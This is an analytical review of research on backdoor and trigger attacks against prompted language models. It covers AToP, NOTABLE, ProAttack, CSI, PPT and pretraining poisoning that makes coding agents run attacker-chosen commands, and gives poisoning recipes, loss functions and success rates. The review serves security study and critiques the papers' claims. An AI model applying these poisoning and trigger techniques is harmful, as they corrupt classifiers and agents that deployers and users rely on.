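BToP only works on people who download the poisoned model. AToP works on the original model from its official source. The attacker takes ordinary sentences, masks a word in each, inserts a candidate trigger *t* and checks how probable the model still finds the missing word *y*. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

*L*(*t*) = (1/|*D′*|) Σ log *F*(*x′*, *t*)_y

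where *F*(*x′*, *t*)_y is now the probability that the model gives to the correct word. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise this probability, while AToP leaves the weights alone and adjusts the trigger to lower it.

The search works much like the one in AutoPrompt, but it keeps the best five candidates at each step instead of one. It needs only 512 sentences per trigger. To imitate a template, it masks a word in the first or last tenth of the text and puts the trigger close to the mask. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers of three and five tokens, some meant to work wherever the mask is and others only when it is on a particular side of the text.

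Since *L* contains no labels, one trigger can work on unrelated tasks. Xu and colleagues give an example of a three-word phrase that changed a fake-news detector's verdict from "fake" to "real" and a hate-speech detector's from "hate" to "harmless".

Many of the triggers look like leftovers from web pages, such as the words on video players, share buttons and email forms, or scraps of page code. Xu and colleagues conclude that they come from the training data. Part of the pretraining text was copied from the internet without proper cleaning, so the model may have learned false associations with these fragments. This is plausible, but their only evidence is what the triggers look like. They did not train a model on cleaner text to see whether such triggers disappeared.

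### Comparing AToP with random words

AToP's best set of triggers, each five tokens long and suited to the position of the blank, succeeded on 49.9% of inputs on average. The table compares them with random words, giving percentages with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Task | Accuracy without triggers | Success of five random words | Success of AToP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 17.7 ± 13.9 | 36.0 ± 21.2 |
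| Fake news | 76.8 | 12.8 ± 7.9 | 61.8 ± 23.9 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 29.2 ± 16.9 | 51.1 ± 17.4 |
| IMDB | 85.7 | 8.1 ± 5.4 | 43.7 ± 7.4 |
| SST | 85.5 | 33.0 ± 21.0 | 62.6 ± 21.6 |
| News topics | 87.1 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 43.9 ± 38.3 |

Random words succeeded on about 18% of inputs on average, so the search accounts for roughly 32 of AToP's 50 percentage points. The rest reflects how fragile the classifiers already were to irrelevant words. The standard deviations are also large. On news topics, AToP's is nearly as large as its average success rate, so an attacker who knows nothing about the template could do very well or achieve almost nothing.

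The attacker also gets three tries with each input, because both AToP and the random baseline use sets of three triggers. If each trigger worked independently on 20% of inputs, at least one of the three would work on 49%. The comparison with random words is still fair, but an attacker who can submit a text only once should expect a lower success rate than the one in the table.

Hand-written templates resisted AToP better than null prompts did, which is a reason to use them even though Logan and colleagues had found that null prompts lose little accuracy on many tasks. The position of the blank had no clear effect. Training on more examples weakened AToP's triggers but made little difference to BToP's.

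Xu and colleagues also tested the triggers they had found on RoBERTa-large against classifiers based on BERT-large. The best set succeeded on about 41% of inputs on average, but only 19% on IMDB. They report no random baseline for BERT, so it isn't clear how much of this success comes from the trigger search. The result also fits poorly with the explanation about web pages. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which should contain far fewer button labels and scraps of page code than text copied from the wider internet. If the triggers do transfer to BERT, part of their effect may come from something other than the web page remnants in RoBERTa's training data.

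### Models with a new output layer

If AToP works because prompt-based fine-tuning stays close to pretraining, it should work less well on models that have moved further from it. Xu and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with conventional fine-tuning, where a new output layer takes its input from the vector at a special marker instead of at a mask. For this test, they changed the search to look for triggers that moved the marker's vector as far as possible in the pretrained model.

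This attack barely worked. Five-token triggers succeeded on about 9% of inputs on average, compared with 7% for random words, and three-token triggers did slightly worse than random words. Plots of the vectors may explain these low rates. Fine-tuning moved the marker's vector far from its position after pretraining, while adding a trigger hardly moved it. With a template, by contrast, the trigger clearly shifted the vector at the mask in most cases.

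This is the best evidence in the study for the claim about inheritance, but the two searches had different goals. AToP looked for triggers that made the pretrained model fail at its own task of filling in a blank, which is also what the prompted classifier does. The marker had no comparable task, so the other search could only look for triggers that changed its vector, and such a change needn't affect the answer. Xu and colleagues write that they have not been able to construct better triggers for these models "so far", so a better search might still find some.

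### NOTABLE: connecting triggers to words

BToP's triggers get their labels by accident during fine-tuning, so a different template might disrupt the link between them. *NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor meant to work with any task and any kind of template. It keeps BToP's threat model, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned model without knowing what people will use it for. But it connects each trigger to words that people are likely to use as labels, called anchors, instead of to an arbitrary vector.

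They chose five anchors by hand for each of two meanings, including "yes", "good" and "real" for positive and "no", "bad" and "fake" for negative. To find 25 more for each, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the mask and took the vocabulary words it scored highest. Some of these words are odd, such as "clarinet" and "parachute" on the positive list. With both kinds of anchor, the attack's success rate was nearly 100% on toxic Twitter messages and on IMDB. It fell to 70% on the Twitter messages with only the hand-picked words, and to 68% on IMDB with only the searched words.

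Mei and colleagues planted the backdoor using restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. They inserted a trigger into 10% of the texts and trained the model to predict an anchor whenever the trigger appeared. If a user later builds a classifier that maps "good" to positive and "bad" to negative, the trigger already pushes it towards "good", so the attacker doesn't have to wait for fine-tuning to link the trigger to a label.

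They tested BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on six tasks after retraining on clean data. The training sets were much larger than those Xu and colleagues used, with 5,000 examples for SST-2, the film-review task. On BERT, the success rate (the share of triggered inputs that wrongly receive the attacker's target label) was 100% on four tasks, 93.9% on CB and 91.3% on BoolQ. The same trigger in an unpoisoned BERT gave rates of 9% to 19% on five of the tasks and 47% on RTE, so the 100% on RTE overstates the backdoor's effect. The backdoor lowered BERT's accuracy on inputs without the trigger by at most 1.3 percentage points.

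Mei and colleagues also compared NOTABLE with BToP under hand-written templates and templates found by a program. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | BToP, hand-written | BToP, searched | NOTABLE, hand-written | NOTABLE, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BoolQ | 80.1 | 15.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Toxic Twitter messages | 93.5 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

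With hand-written templates, BToP works nearly as well as NOTABLE on two of the tasks, but it depends much more on the template. On BoolQ, a searched template removed most of BToP's effect. NOTABLE also worked with soft prompts, with success rates on RoBERTa-large ranging from 88.0% on BoolQ to 99.9% on the Twitter messages.

Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to where the backdoor is in the model. A language model passes the tokens' embeddings through an encoder, a stack of layers that relate the tokens to one another. When they kept the encoder fixed and let only the embeddings change during poisoning, NOTABLE's success rate dropped to 35% on SST-2 and about 14% on IMDB and Twitter. When they kept the embeddings fixed and trained the encoder, the rate stayed above 99%. These results show that NOTABLE needs the encoder, but they don't establish that BToP fails to use it. Mei and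 colleagues describe BToP as an attack on embeddings, but its loss is computed on the encoder's output vector at the mask, so training can change the encoder too. A simpler explanation for NOTABLE's advantage is that its target is a meaningful word.

NOTABLE also gives evidence that inherited backdoors don't depend on prompting. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models without a template on three tasks and tried eight triggers, each of which succeeded at least 98.5% of the time. Avoiding templates therefore gives no protection against a supplier who plants triggers this way. The evidence that prompting is more vulnerable than conventional fine-tuning is limited to triggers found by searching.

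Mei and colleagues worked mostly on tasks with two answers and left text generation for later. In both BToP and NOTABLE, the attacker must also insert a strange token into the input, which a filter for out-of-place words might detect. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) avoids this by using the template itself as the trigger.

### Tests on larger and newer models

RoBERTa-large and BERT are small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters, and few new applications would use them this way. Later studies have examined parts of the inheritance claim on open-weight chat models. They mostly test whether a weakness survives further training and, unlike Xu and colleagues, do not compare templates with new output layers.

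*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024), by a separate team, is the most direct successor to AToP for searched triggers. It uses the same base model and the same six tasks, but adds a second term to the search, weighted by α, that favours triggers whose tokens plausibly follow one another. At the best value of α for each task, the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of inputs, although picking the best value afterwards inflates this figure. ChatGPT usually judged the triggers more natural than AToP's, but Xu and Wang admit that people still found them unnatural.

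Xu and Wang then tried triggers found on RoBERTa-large against fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, where the triggers did much better than random words. They could not fine-tune GPT-3.5 in this way, so they inserted the triggers into its input. The triggers changed 24% of correct answers on film reviews, 62% on news topics and 64% on fake news. The fake news figure means little, because GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time without triggers on a task with two possible answers. There is no random-word baseline for GPT-3.5 either.

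*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found the same inheritance in attacks on safety training. Adversarial prompts discovered on a released chat model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than on models with a different origin. The released models included versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma.

Among attacks that plant triggers in large models, *TrojFM* (2024) is the most similar to BToP. It also trains a model to produce similar internal vectors whenever a trigger is present, whatever the text means. *TrojFM* tested models including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small laboratory could carry out this kind of attack even on large models.

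Fine-tuning can weaken planted triggers, though. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that users repeatedly fine-tune on clean data. Existing backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, fine-tuning on news topics reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%.

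An attacker can design a trigger to survive clean fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues searched for one that makes learning the backdoor change the model in a similar direction to learning the ordinary task. They measured this by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. An ordinary trigger scored 0.20, and its success on film reviews fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The optimised trigger scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%, because each step that improved the model on the clean task also tended to reinforce the backdoor. Across several models and sequences of tasks, the optimised backdoor kept over 99% of its effect. However, this attacker must choose a target task and have data for it, while the attackers in BToP and NOTABLE don't need to know the task.

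In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less control over the model. The attacker can't alter the training method and can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of the total. Hu and colleagues trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command the attacker chose.

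The attack's success depended heavily on the type of trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, similar to the rare tokens in BToP. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table covers the poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, and shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the clean training.

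| Model size | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

With 32 attempts, an 8% chance of success per attempt would give a 93% chance of at least one success, so these rates are not comparable with those for classifiers. But in the controls, unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

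The backdoor also became more effective during the first stage of clean training. Before that stage, the model had not learned the chat format of the test requests, and the success rate was low. Afterward, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 92.0% with the file-path trigger, and two further stages of clean training barely changed it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, but their largest model is far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

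## ProAttack: the prompt itself as the trigger

ProAttack is a backdoor attack that uses an ordinary prompt as its trigger instead of a strange token. A prompted classifier has a prompt around every input anyway, so finding one there doesn't look suspicious. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues start from this fact and ask whether a prompt can serve as a trigger and how an attacker would make it one.

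The attacker poisons the training data for one task and does not change the pretrained model. The attacker therefore knows the task and its labels in advance, and can choose which answer the trigger produces.

### Building the training set

The attacker needs at least two prompts for the same task. For film reviews, Zhao and colleagues used prompts such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" and "The sentiment of this sentence is", each with a blank for the answer. Here, *p* is the prompt that will become the trigger and *c* is the clean one.

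Suppose the target label is "positive". The attacker puts *p* in front of some of the positive training reviews and *c* in front of every other review, whether positive or negative. The reviews and their labels stay as they were. With *n* training examples, of which the attacker poisons *m*, the new training set consists of

*x′* = PE(*x*, *p*) for *m* examples, all from the target class
*x′* = PE(*x*, *c*) for the other *n* − *m* examples

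where PE, short for "prompt engineering", is the function that adds a prompt to a text *x*.

The deployer then fine-tunes a model on this set in the usual way. The loss for each example is the cross-entropy ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Zhao and colleagues write the total as

*L* = E_clean[ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *y*)] + E_poisoned[ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *y*)]

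where *f* is the model, *y* is the correct label and E stands for an average. Taken literally, this gives the poisoned examples as much weight as all the others together, which an attacker who only supplies data could not arrange. But the paper also describes training on the two groups merged into a single dataset, and that requires no cooperation from the deployer.

If the attack works, the trained classifier labels inputs with *c* normally and labels every input with *p* "positive". During training, *p* appears with only one label, unlike the remark about soup stock in Webson and Pavlick's experiments.

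Any classifier that trains on the prompt and the text together could learn that *p* goes with one label, so the attack doesn't depend on having the model fill in a blank. Zhao and colleagues write that the prediction at the blank decides the sentiment, but they also describe a classifier that turns the whole text into a vector and passes it to an output layer. Their two prompts for judging grammar have no blank.

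### Results on full training sets

The table shows results for the base version of BERT. The attack success rate is the percentage of test inputs with *p* that the model wrongly assigns to the target class.

| Task | Training examples | Poisoned | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy with poisoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,920 | 1,000 | 91.61 | 91.68 | 100 |
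| OLID (offensive tweets) | 11,915 | 1,000 | 84.57 | 84.49 | 100 |
| AG's News (four topics) | 128,000 | 9,000 | 93.85 | 93.55 | 99.54 |

A deployer who measured accuracy with *c* would see nothing wrong. BERT-large gave similar results, with success rates of at least 99%. Another table in the paper has slightly different figures for OLID, which show that poisoning lowers BERT-base's accuracy by about one point, still too little to arouse suspicion.

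Zhao and colleagues do not report how often *p* produces the target label in a model without a backdoor. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports this rate for one of the film-review prompts. With that prompt, an unpoisoned BERT labelled 11.2% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 99.8% for a model poisoned with ProAttack. Most of the effect therefore comes from the poisoning.

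The attack needs many poisoned examples. On SST-2 the attacker altered 14% of the training set. All of those reviews are positive, so they make up about 29% of the target class if the two classes are equally large. On AG's News the corresponding share is 28%. This is generally true of clean-label attacks, which often need up to ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks that change labels, according to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023).

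The likely reason is that the model can fit a falsely labeled example, such as a review full of complaints labeled "positive", only by relying on the trigger. When a review full of praise has the same label, its words already account for the label, so the model has less need to learn anything about the prompt.

### Results with 16 examples per class

Zhao and colleagues also tested the few-shot setting on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They used 16 training examples per class, or 24 for OLID. Each cell below shows the accuracy of a prompted model without poisoning, followed by an arrow, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack success rate in brackets.

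| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.1 → 81.1 (96.5) | 87.9 → 74.3 (100) | 76.4 → 66.6 (100) | 82.9 → 76.1 (99.9) |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 69.0 → 65.0 (96.7) | 64.8 → 61.5 (91.2) | 72.4 → 67.4 (92.1) | 69.1 → 63.8 (97.5) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 72.1 → 71.2 (100) | 64.8 → 68.7 (100) | 60.6 → 69.1 (100) | 68.1 → 70.4 (97.4) |
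| MR (film reviews) | 79.9 → 75.7 (100) | 72.5 → 77.9 (93.3) | 82.6 → 75.9 (96.6) | 73.8 → 70.3 (83.5) |
| TREC (six types of question) | 84.2 → 80.4 (99.0) | 82.6 → 85.8 (90.8) | 81.8 → 80.8 (99.8) | 81.8 → 82.2 (95.4) |

The success rate was above 90% in 19 of the 20 cases. This makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the number of poisoned examples varied from four to ten and the paper reports the result for whichever number worked best in each case.

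Clean accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 cases, by as much as 13.6 points for RoBERTa on SST-2. Zhao and colleagues write that clean accuracy improved significantly in this setting, but they compare the poisoned model with one trained without any prompt. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 50.2% without a prompt, 74.3% with a prompt and poisoned data, and 87.9% with a prompt and clean data. Someone who knew what to expect from prompt-based training might well notice the drop.

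### Counting prompts and labels

A simple count suggests why the attack works with so few examples and why it can lower clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues do not make this argument, and their experiments don't test it directly. Take GPT-Neo on SST-2, where the attacker poisoned 10 of the 32 training reviews:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt *p* | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt *c* | 6 | 16 |

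All ten training reviews that use prompt *p* are labeled "positive". No training example contradicts the rule "if you see *p*, answer positive", which is much simpler than judging a review's tone. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the loss on those ten reviews without making the model better at using their words.

The attacker has also linked *c* to negative reviews. Only 6 of the 22 reviews with *c* (27%) are positive, compared with half of the whole training set. A model that learned from this imbalance would lean towards "negative" whenever it saw *c*, which is the prompt on every clean test input.

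Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model treats the prompt and the words of a review as separate pieces of evidence. Prompt *c* appears on 6 of the 16 positive reviews and on all 16 negative ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds of "positive" by

(6/16) / (16/16) = 0.375

If the words of a mildly favourable review give it a 60% chance of being positive, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.375 lowers them to 0.56 to 1, or a 36% chance, so the model now answers "negative". Any review whose words give it a 50% to 73% chance of being positive would also switch from "positive" to "negative". The model would now be right about the reviews in that range that really are negative. But if its estimates from the words were sound, most of them are positive, so overall accuracy would fall.

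The same calculation explains why poisoning did so little damage with the full training set. If half of SST-2's 6,920 training reviews are positive, *c* appears on 2,460 of the 3,460 positive reviews and multiplies the odds by only 0.71. The model also learns far more about the words from thousands of reviews than from 32, so fewer of its predictions are close enough to even odds for *c* to change them.

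If this explanation is right, clean accuracy should fall as the number of poisoned examples rises. The table gives the SST-2 results for two of the models, with attack success in brackets.

| Poisoned reviews (of 32) | Share of reviews with *c* that are positive | RoBERTa | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 87.9 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 47% | 85.8 (23.8) | 76.8 (52.2) |
| 4 | 43% | 87.6 (84.9) | 75.0 (84.5) |
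| 6 | 38% | 80.4 (87.1) | 75.6 (96.2) |
| 8 | 33% | 69.5 (100) | 70.2 (95.9) |
| 10 | 27% | 64.5 (100) | 76.1 (99.9) |

RoBERTa's accuracy fits the prediction well, falling 23 points by the time ten reviews carry the trigger. GPT-Neo's doesn't fit, because it falls six points with only two poisoned reviews and is almost the same with ten. The imbalance can't be the only cause, and chance also affects results with training sets this small. For example, RoBERTa's 74.3% in the earlier table came from five poisoned reviews, but it scored higher with both four and six.

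On CoLA, three of the four models became more accurate after poisoning. A bias towards one label could also cause this if the favoured label is the more common one in the test set. Errors broken down by class would help to test this explanation, but the paper does not report them. If the explanation is right, the extra mistakes on SST-2 should mostly be reviews from the target class that the model assigns to the other class.

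Zhao and colleagues also plotted the vectors that the models compute for each text, after reducing them to two dimensions. The vectors from the poisoned models formed extra clusters that matched none of the real classes. The researchers conclude that different prompts lead the model to learn different groups of features. This conclusion fits the counting argument but doesn't explain the lost accuracy.

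### Six poisoned examples

Zhao and colleagues claim that six poisoned examples are enough for a success rate above 95% with GPT-Neo on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC. But their table shows a rate of 63.8% for MR. They may have meant CoLA, where it was 97.4%. News coverage, such as Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026), has repeated the claimed number.

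In these experiments a class has 16 examples, or 24 in OLID, so six poisoned examples are 38% of the target class, or 25% in OLID. That is about the same share as in the experiments with full training sets. Poisoning six reviews in the full SST-2 training set would alter less than 0.1% of it, and nothing in these results suggests that this would work. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1,000 reviews there to reach a 100% attack success rate.

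The result also depends on the model. With six poisoned examples, GPT-Neo and XLNet each exceeded a 95% success rate on four of the five tasks, but BERT and RoBERTa did so only on TREC. The worst case was RoBERTa on OLID, where the success rate was 34% and clean accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced two-label test. A model that inaccurate would not be useful to deploy, so the attacker would gain nothing from poisoning it.

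Few-shot training sets are also easy to inspect. A deployer can read 32 reviews in a few minutes and would see that some begin with a different question from the rest. With slightly more attention, they would notice that all of those reviews are positive.

### Who chooses the prompt?

ProAttack requires the trigger to appear around some inputs and not others. In a word-based attack, the attacker can simply add the trigger word to chosen texts. A prompt, however, normally comes from the deployer, who uses the same one for every input.

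A website might fine-tune a classifier on a poisoned dataset to catch abusive comments, with "harmless" as the target label. If the site puts *c* around every comment, the trigger never appears and the backdoor stays inactive. If it puts *p* around every comment, the classifier labels nearly everything "harmless". The site would notice this the first time it tested the classifier, because an attack success rate of 100% would lower accuracy to about 50% on a balanced test set with two classes.

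So the attack can stay hidden and still be useful only if someone uses *p* for chosen inputs and *c* for the rest. An employee who can change the prompt for particular requests could do this, as could a user of an application that offers several prompts. The supplier of a shared template could also replace *c* with *p* in an update, but that would switch the attack on for every input, and the deployer would soon notice if anyone was checking the results.

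An outsider who controls only the comment might try typing the words of *p* into it. The classifier's input would then have *c* around the comment and *p* inside it. Zhao and colleagues always replace one prompt with the other, so their results don't show which prompt would determine the output when both are present.

Someone who controls the prompt still gains a lot from the backdoor. An ordinary question about sentiment gives its writer little control over the answer, as the 11.2% for the unpoisoned BERT shows. After poisoning, the writer can choose between two ordinary questions to decide whether the model classifies the text normally or returns a fixed label.

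Shuai Zhao, ProAttack's first author, told Help Net Security that "users in real-world applications often adopt publicly available or shared prompt templates" and that an attacker could tamper with the prompts in open-source datasets or other shared resources. He added that the attack is feasible in systems that generate data automatically, because the labels are correct and the text looks natural.

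This account convincingly explains how the poison could get into the training data. PromptSource collected several prompt wordings for each dataset, so training data with more than one prompt need not look suspicious. The account explains less convincingly who uses *p* later, because a deployer who copies *p* from a public library and applies it to every input has the broken classifier described above.

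A deployer who suspected this kind of tampering could also count how often each prompt appears with each label. Under ProAttack, one prompt appears with only one label, whereas in an untampered dataset every prompt should appear with every label.

### When users write their own instructions

The difficulty is smaller in applications where people type their own requests, because the prompt then varies naturally between inputs. A 2025 journal version of the study, *Clean-label backdoor attack and defence*, includes a test of this kind, in which a model summarises radiology reports. It also proposes a defence that limits how much of the model can change during fine-tuning.

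*Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), a research summary by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where part of the team works, describes the triggers as everyday phrases that someone might use to ask for a summary. When the request contained one, the poisoned model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time. Its summaries scored close to those of clean models on quality, according to Help Net Security.

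A wrong answer here could do more harm than misclassifying a film review, and the model is writing text instead of choosing a label. But the figure is harder to interpret than the classification results because NTU gives no rate for an unpoisoned model. For the attack to count as clean-label, "no treatment needed" must also have been a correct summary of the training reports that carried the trigger. An attacker would need enough such reports, and would again have to use one prompt wording for them and other wordings for the rest.

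An everyday trigger phrase also has a drawback for the attacker, because doctors who know nothing about the attack will sometimes type it. That may be acceptable if the attacker wants to cause harm at random, but each accidental use could expose an attack meant to control particular answers without anyone noticing.

### Prompts that resemble the trigger

Accidental use of the trigger is a bigger problem than its exact wording suggests, because similar prompts also activate the backdoor. Xie and colleagues trained a poisoned BERT on SST-2, then tested four variants of the trigger that had not been part of the attack. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the model labelled as positive with each prompt.

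| Prompt | Unpoisoned model | ProAttack |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" (the trigger) | 11.2 | 99.8 |
| "What is the sentiment of the sentence?" | 11.0 | 99.0 |
| "Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence" | 10.8 | 96.6 |
| "The sentiment of the following sentence?" | 10.8 | 93.9 |
| "Is the sentiment of the following sentence" | 6.4 | 77.5 |

The training data didn't teach the model to distinguish these prompts from the trigger. Its only prompts were *p* and *c*, so the model could learn any feature that separates those two, and a new prompt that looks more like *p* than *c* can set off the backdoor. A deployer who wrote their own question might well choose one of these wordings, and the classifier would then label almost everything positive. Xie and colleagues also describe ProAttack's performance as inconsistent and blame its hand-written prompts.

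The false trigger rate measures the problem as the attack success rate of text that resembles the trigger but isn't the trigger. The standard remedy is to add negative examples to the training data. The attacker puts fragments of the trigger around correctly labelled examples from every class. The fragments then no longer indicate any particular label, so the model has to learn to respond to the complete trigger.

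This made ProAttack more selective but much weaker. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, the average false trigger rate stayed below 15% at poisoning rates of up to 5%. But when the attacker poisoned only 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the target class, the trigger itself worked on only about 20% of inputs, not far above the 11% for an unpoisoned model.

### CSI: making the prompt easier to learn

Xie and colleagues propose Contrastive Shortcut Injection (CSI), an attack meant to recover the lost strength. They think of a backdoor as a shortcut, a simple pattern that the model uses because it is easier to learn than the real task. The model should be more likely to use the shortcut when the trigger strongly indicates the target label and the surrounding text indicates it only weakly. CSI therefore chooses both the examples to poison and the wording of the trigger.

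To choose the examples, the attacker trains a clean model on the task and looks at its raw scores, or logits, for examples from the target class. With *K* classes, target class *t* and a score *L*ₖ(*x*) for each class *k*, the measure is

Δ*L*(*x*) = *L*ₜ(*x*) − 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ *L*ₖ(*x*), summed over all classes except *t*

This is the target class's lead over the average of the others. Suppose one positive review scores 5.0 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative", and another scores 2.1 and 1.9. Their leads are 4.0 and 0.2. The attacker poisons the second review because its words barely support its label, so relying on the prompt reduces the model's error more. This partly makes up for the main weakness of clean-label attacks, which is that the model can often learn a correct label from the text instead of the trigger.

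To choose the trigger, the attacker gives a language model a few of the selected examples and has it propose prompts. A program scores each prompt by how strongly it pushes the classifier towards the target label, generates variations of the best ones and repeats. Batorski and colleagues later used a similar search to find their spurious prompts. The resulting text is still readable. Xie and colleagues measured how much each attack's trigger raised the reviews' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The increase was 9 for ProAttack and 12 for CSI, compared with 73 for BToP and 366 for NOTABLE.

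The next table compares ProAttack and CSI on BERT at a poisoning rate of 10%. The false trigger rates are averages over the three variants with the highest rates.

| Task | ProAttack: success | ProAttack: false triggers | CSI: success | CSI: false triggers | Unpoisoned model: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.8 | 76.0 | 100 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| IMDB | 99.3 | 93.0 | 100 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
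| OLID | 100 | 90.7 | 100 | 16.7 | 19.7 |

CSI's clean accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's on all three tasks. This table gives 76% for ProAttack on SST-2, but the three most effective variants in the earlier SST-2 experiment average 96%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is far too high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

CSI also kept much of its effectiveness at low poisoning rates. On SST-2, it succeeded on 85% of inputs at a rate of 1% and on 74% at 0.5%. If these rates refer to the target class, as one of the paper's captions indicates, they correspond to roughly 35 and 17 poisoned reviews, far fewer than ProAttack's 1,000.

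Xie and colleagues also added the components one at a time to see what each contributes. The numbers are attack success rates in per cent.

| Version of the attack | Full training set | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| No negative examples, no CSI | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Negative examples added | 30.7 | 40.4 |
| Selected examples added as well | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| Designed trigger added as well | 100 | 100 |

The negative examples alone reduced the false trigger rate from 80% to 23% with the full training set and from 91% to 17% in the few-shot setting. They account for most of CSI's selectiveness, while its two new components mainly restore the success rate. Selecting examples helped more with the full training set, where the attacker has many to choose from, while the wording of the trigger made the larger difference with only a few examples per class.

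The low poisoning rates appear to count only examples with the complete trigger, but the attacker must also put fragments of the trigger around other examples in every class. The share of the data with altered prompts is therefore higher than 1%, and the paper gives no total.

Xie and colleagues say their attacker knows nothing about the later task, its data or its model. That doesn't match their method, CSI, which trains a clean classifier on the task's training set, ranks the examples in that set and searches for a prompt that favours one of the task's labels. CSI requires at least as much knowledge of the task as ProAttack does.

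It also makes the attacker more dependent on controlling the deployed prompt. A deployer may trigger ProAttack's backdoor by choosing a natural wording, but almost nobody will use CSI's trigger by accident, so the attacker needs a reliable way to put that exact wording around the chosen inputs.

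## Backdoors in learned prompts

ProAttack only works if someone uses one prompt for chosen inputs and another for the rest. An attacker who supplies a learned prompt avoids this requirement, because the deployer can use the same prompt for every input. The backdoor is in the prompt, and the trigger is a word in the input.

Most of these attacks use soft prompts, which one party can train and publish as a small file for others to load into their own copy of the same model. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, lets users load prompts trained by third parties.

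### Training a soft prompt

Du and colleagues put 20 vectors in front of a template that consists of the text, the word "is" and a blank. The vectors start out random. In the base version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers, so the 20 vectors have 15,360 in total, compared with about 110 million in the model.

For each labelled example, the program runs the model on the 20 vectors and the text together and takes the vector *h* that the model computes at the blank. The probability of a label word *w* is then

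*P*(*w*) = softmax(*E*_w · *h*)

where *E*_w is the word's embedding and the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the correct word is "great" and the model gives it a probability of 0.30. The loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20. The program works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each of the 15,360 numbers would affect this loss, then adjusts them slightly to lower it. Next time, "great" might get 0.34, for a loss of 1.08. The model's own weights stay the same throughout.

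Nobody can read the finished prompt as text, because its vectors need not match any real token. IBM's tutorial *Prompt tune a Granite model in Python using watsonx* describes soft prompts as lacking interpretability, which agrees with what Lester and colleagues found. A backdoor also has no separate place in the file, because the same numbers encode both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

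A user can confirm that the base model is the official one and measure the prompt's accuracy on their own examples, but neither check shows what happens when the input contains a word absent from those examples. The user therefore has to trust whoever trained the prompt, and training data they have probably never seen.

### PPT: a poisoned prompt for an untouched model

In Poisoned Prompt Tuning (PPT), the attacker trains a soft prompt on poisoned data and publishes it, for instance on GitHub. The attacker knows which model the victims will use and, in the main experiments, has the full training set for their task.

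The attacker copies some examples from outside the target class, inserts a rare two-letter token into each and changes their labels to the target label *t*. With *p* for the soft prompt, Δ for the trigger and *f* for the model's answer, training looks for the prompt that minimises

E_clean[ℓ(*f*(*x*, *p*), *y*)] + E_poisoned[**1**(*f*(*x* ⊕ Δ, *p*) ≠ *t*)]

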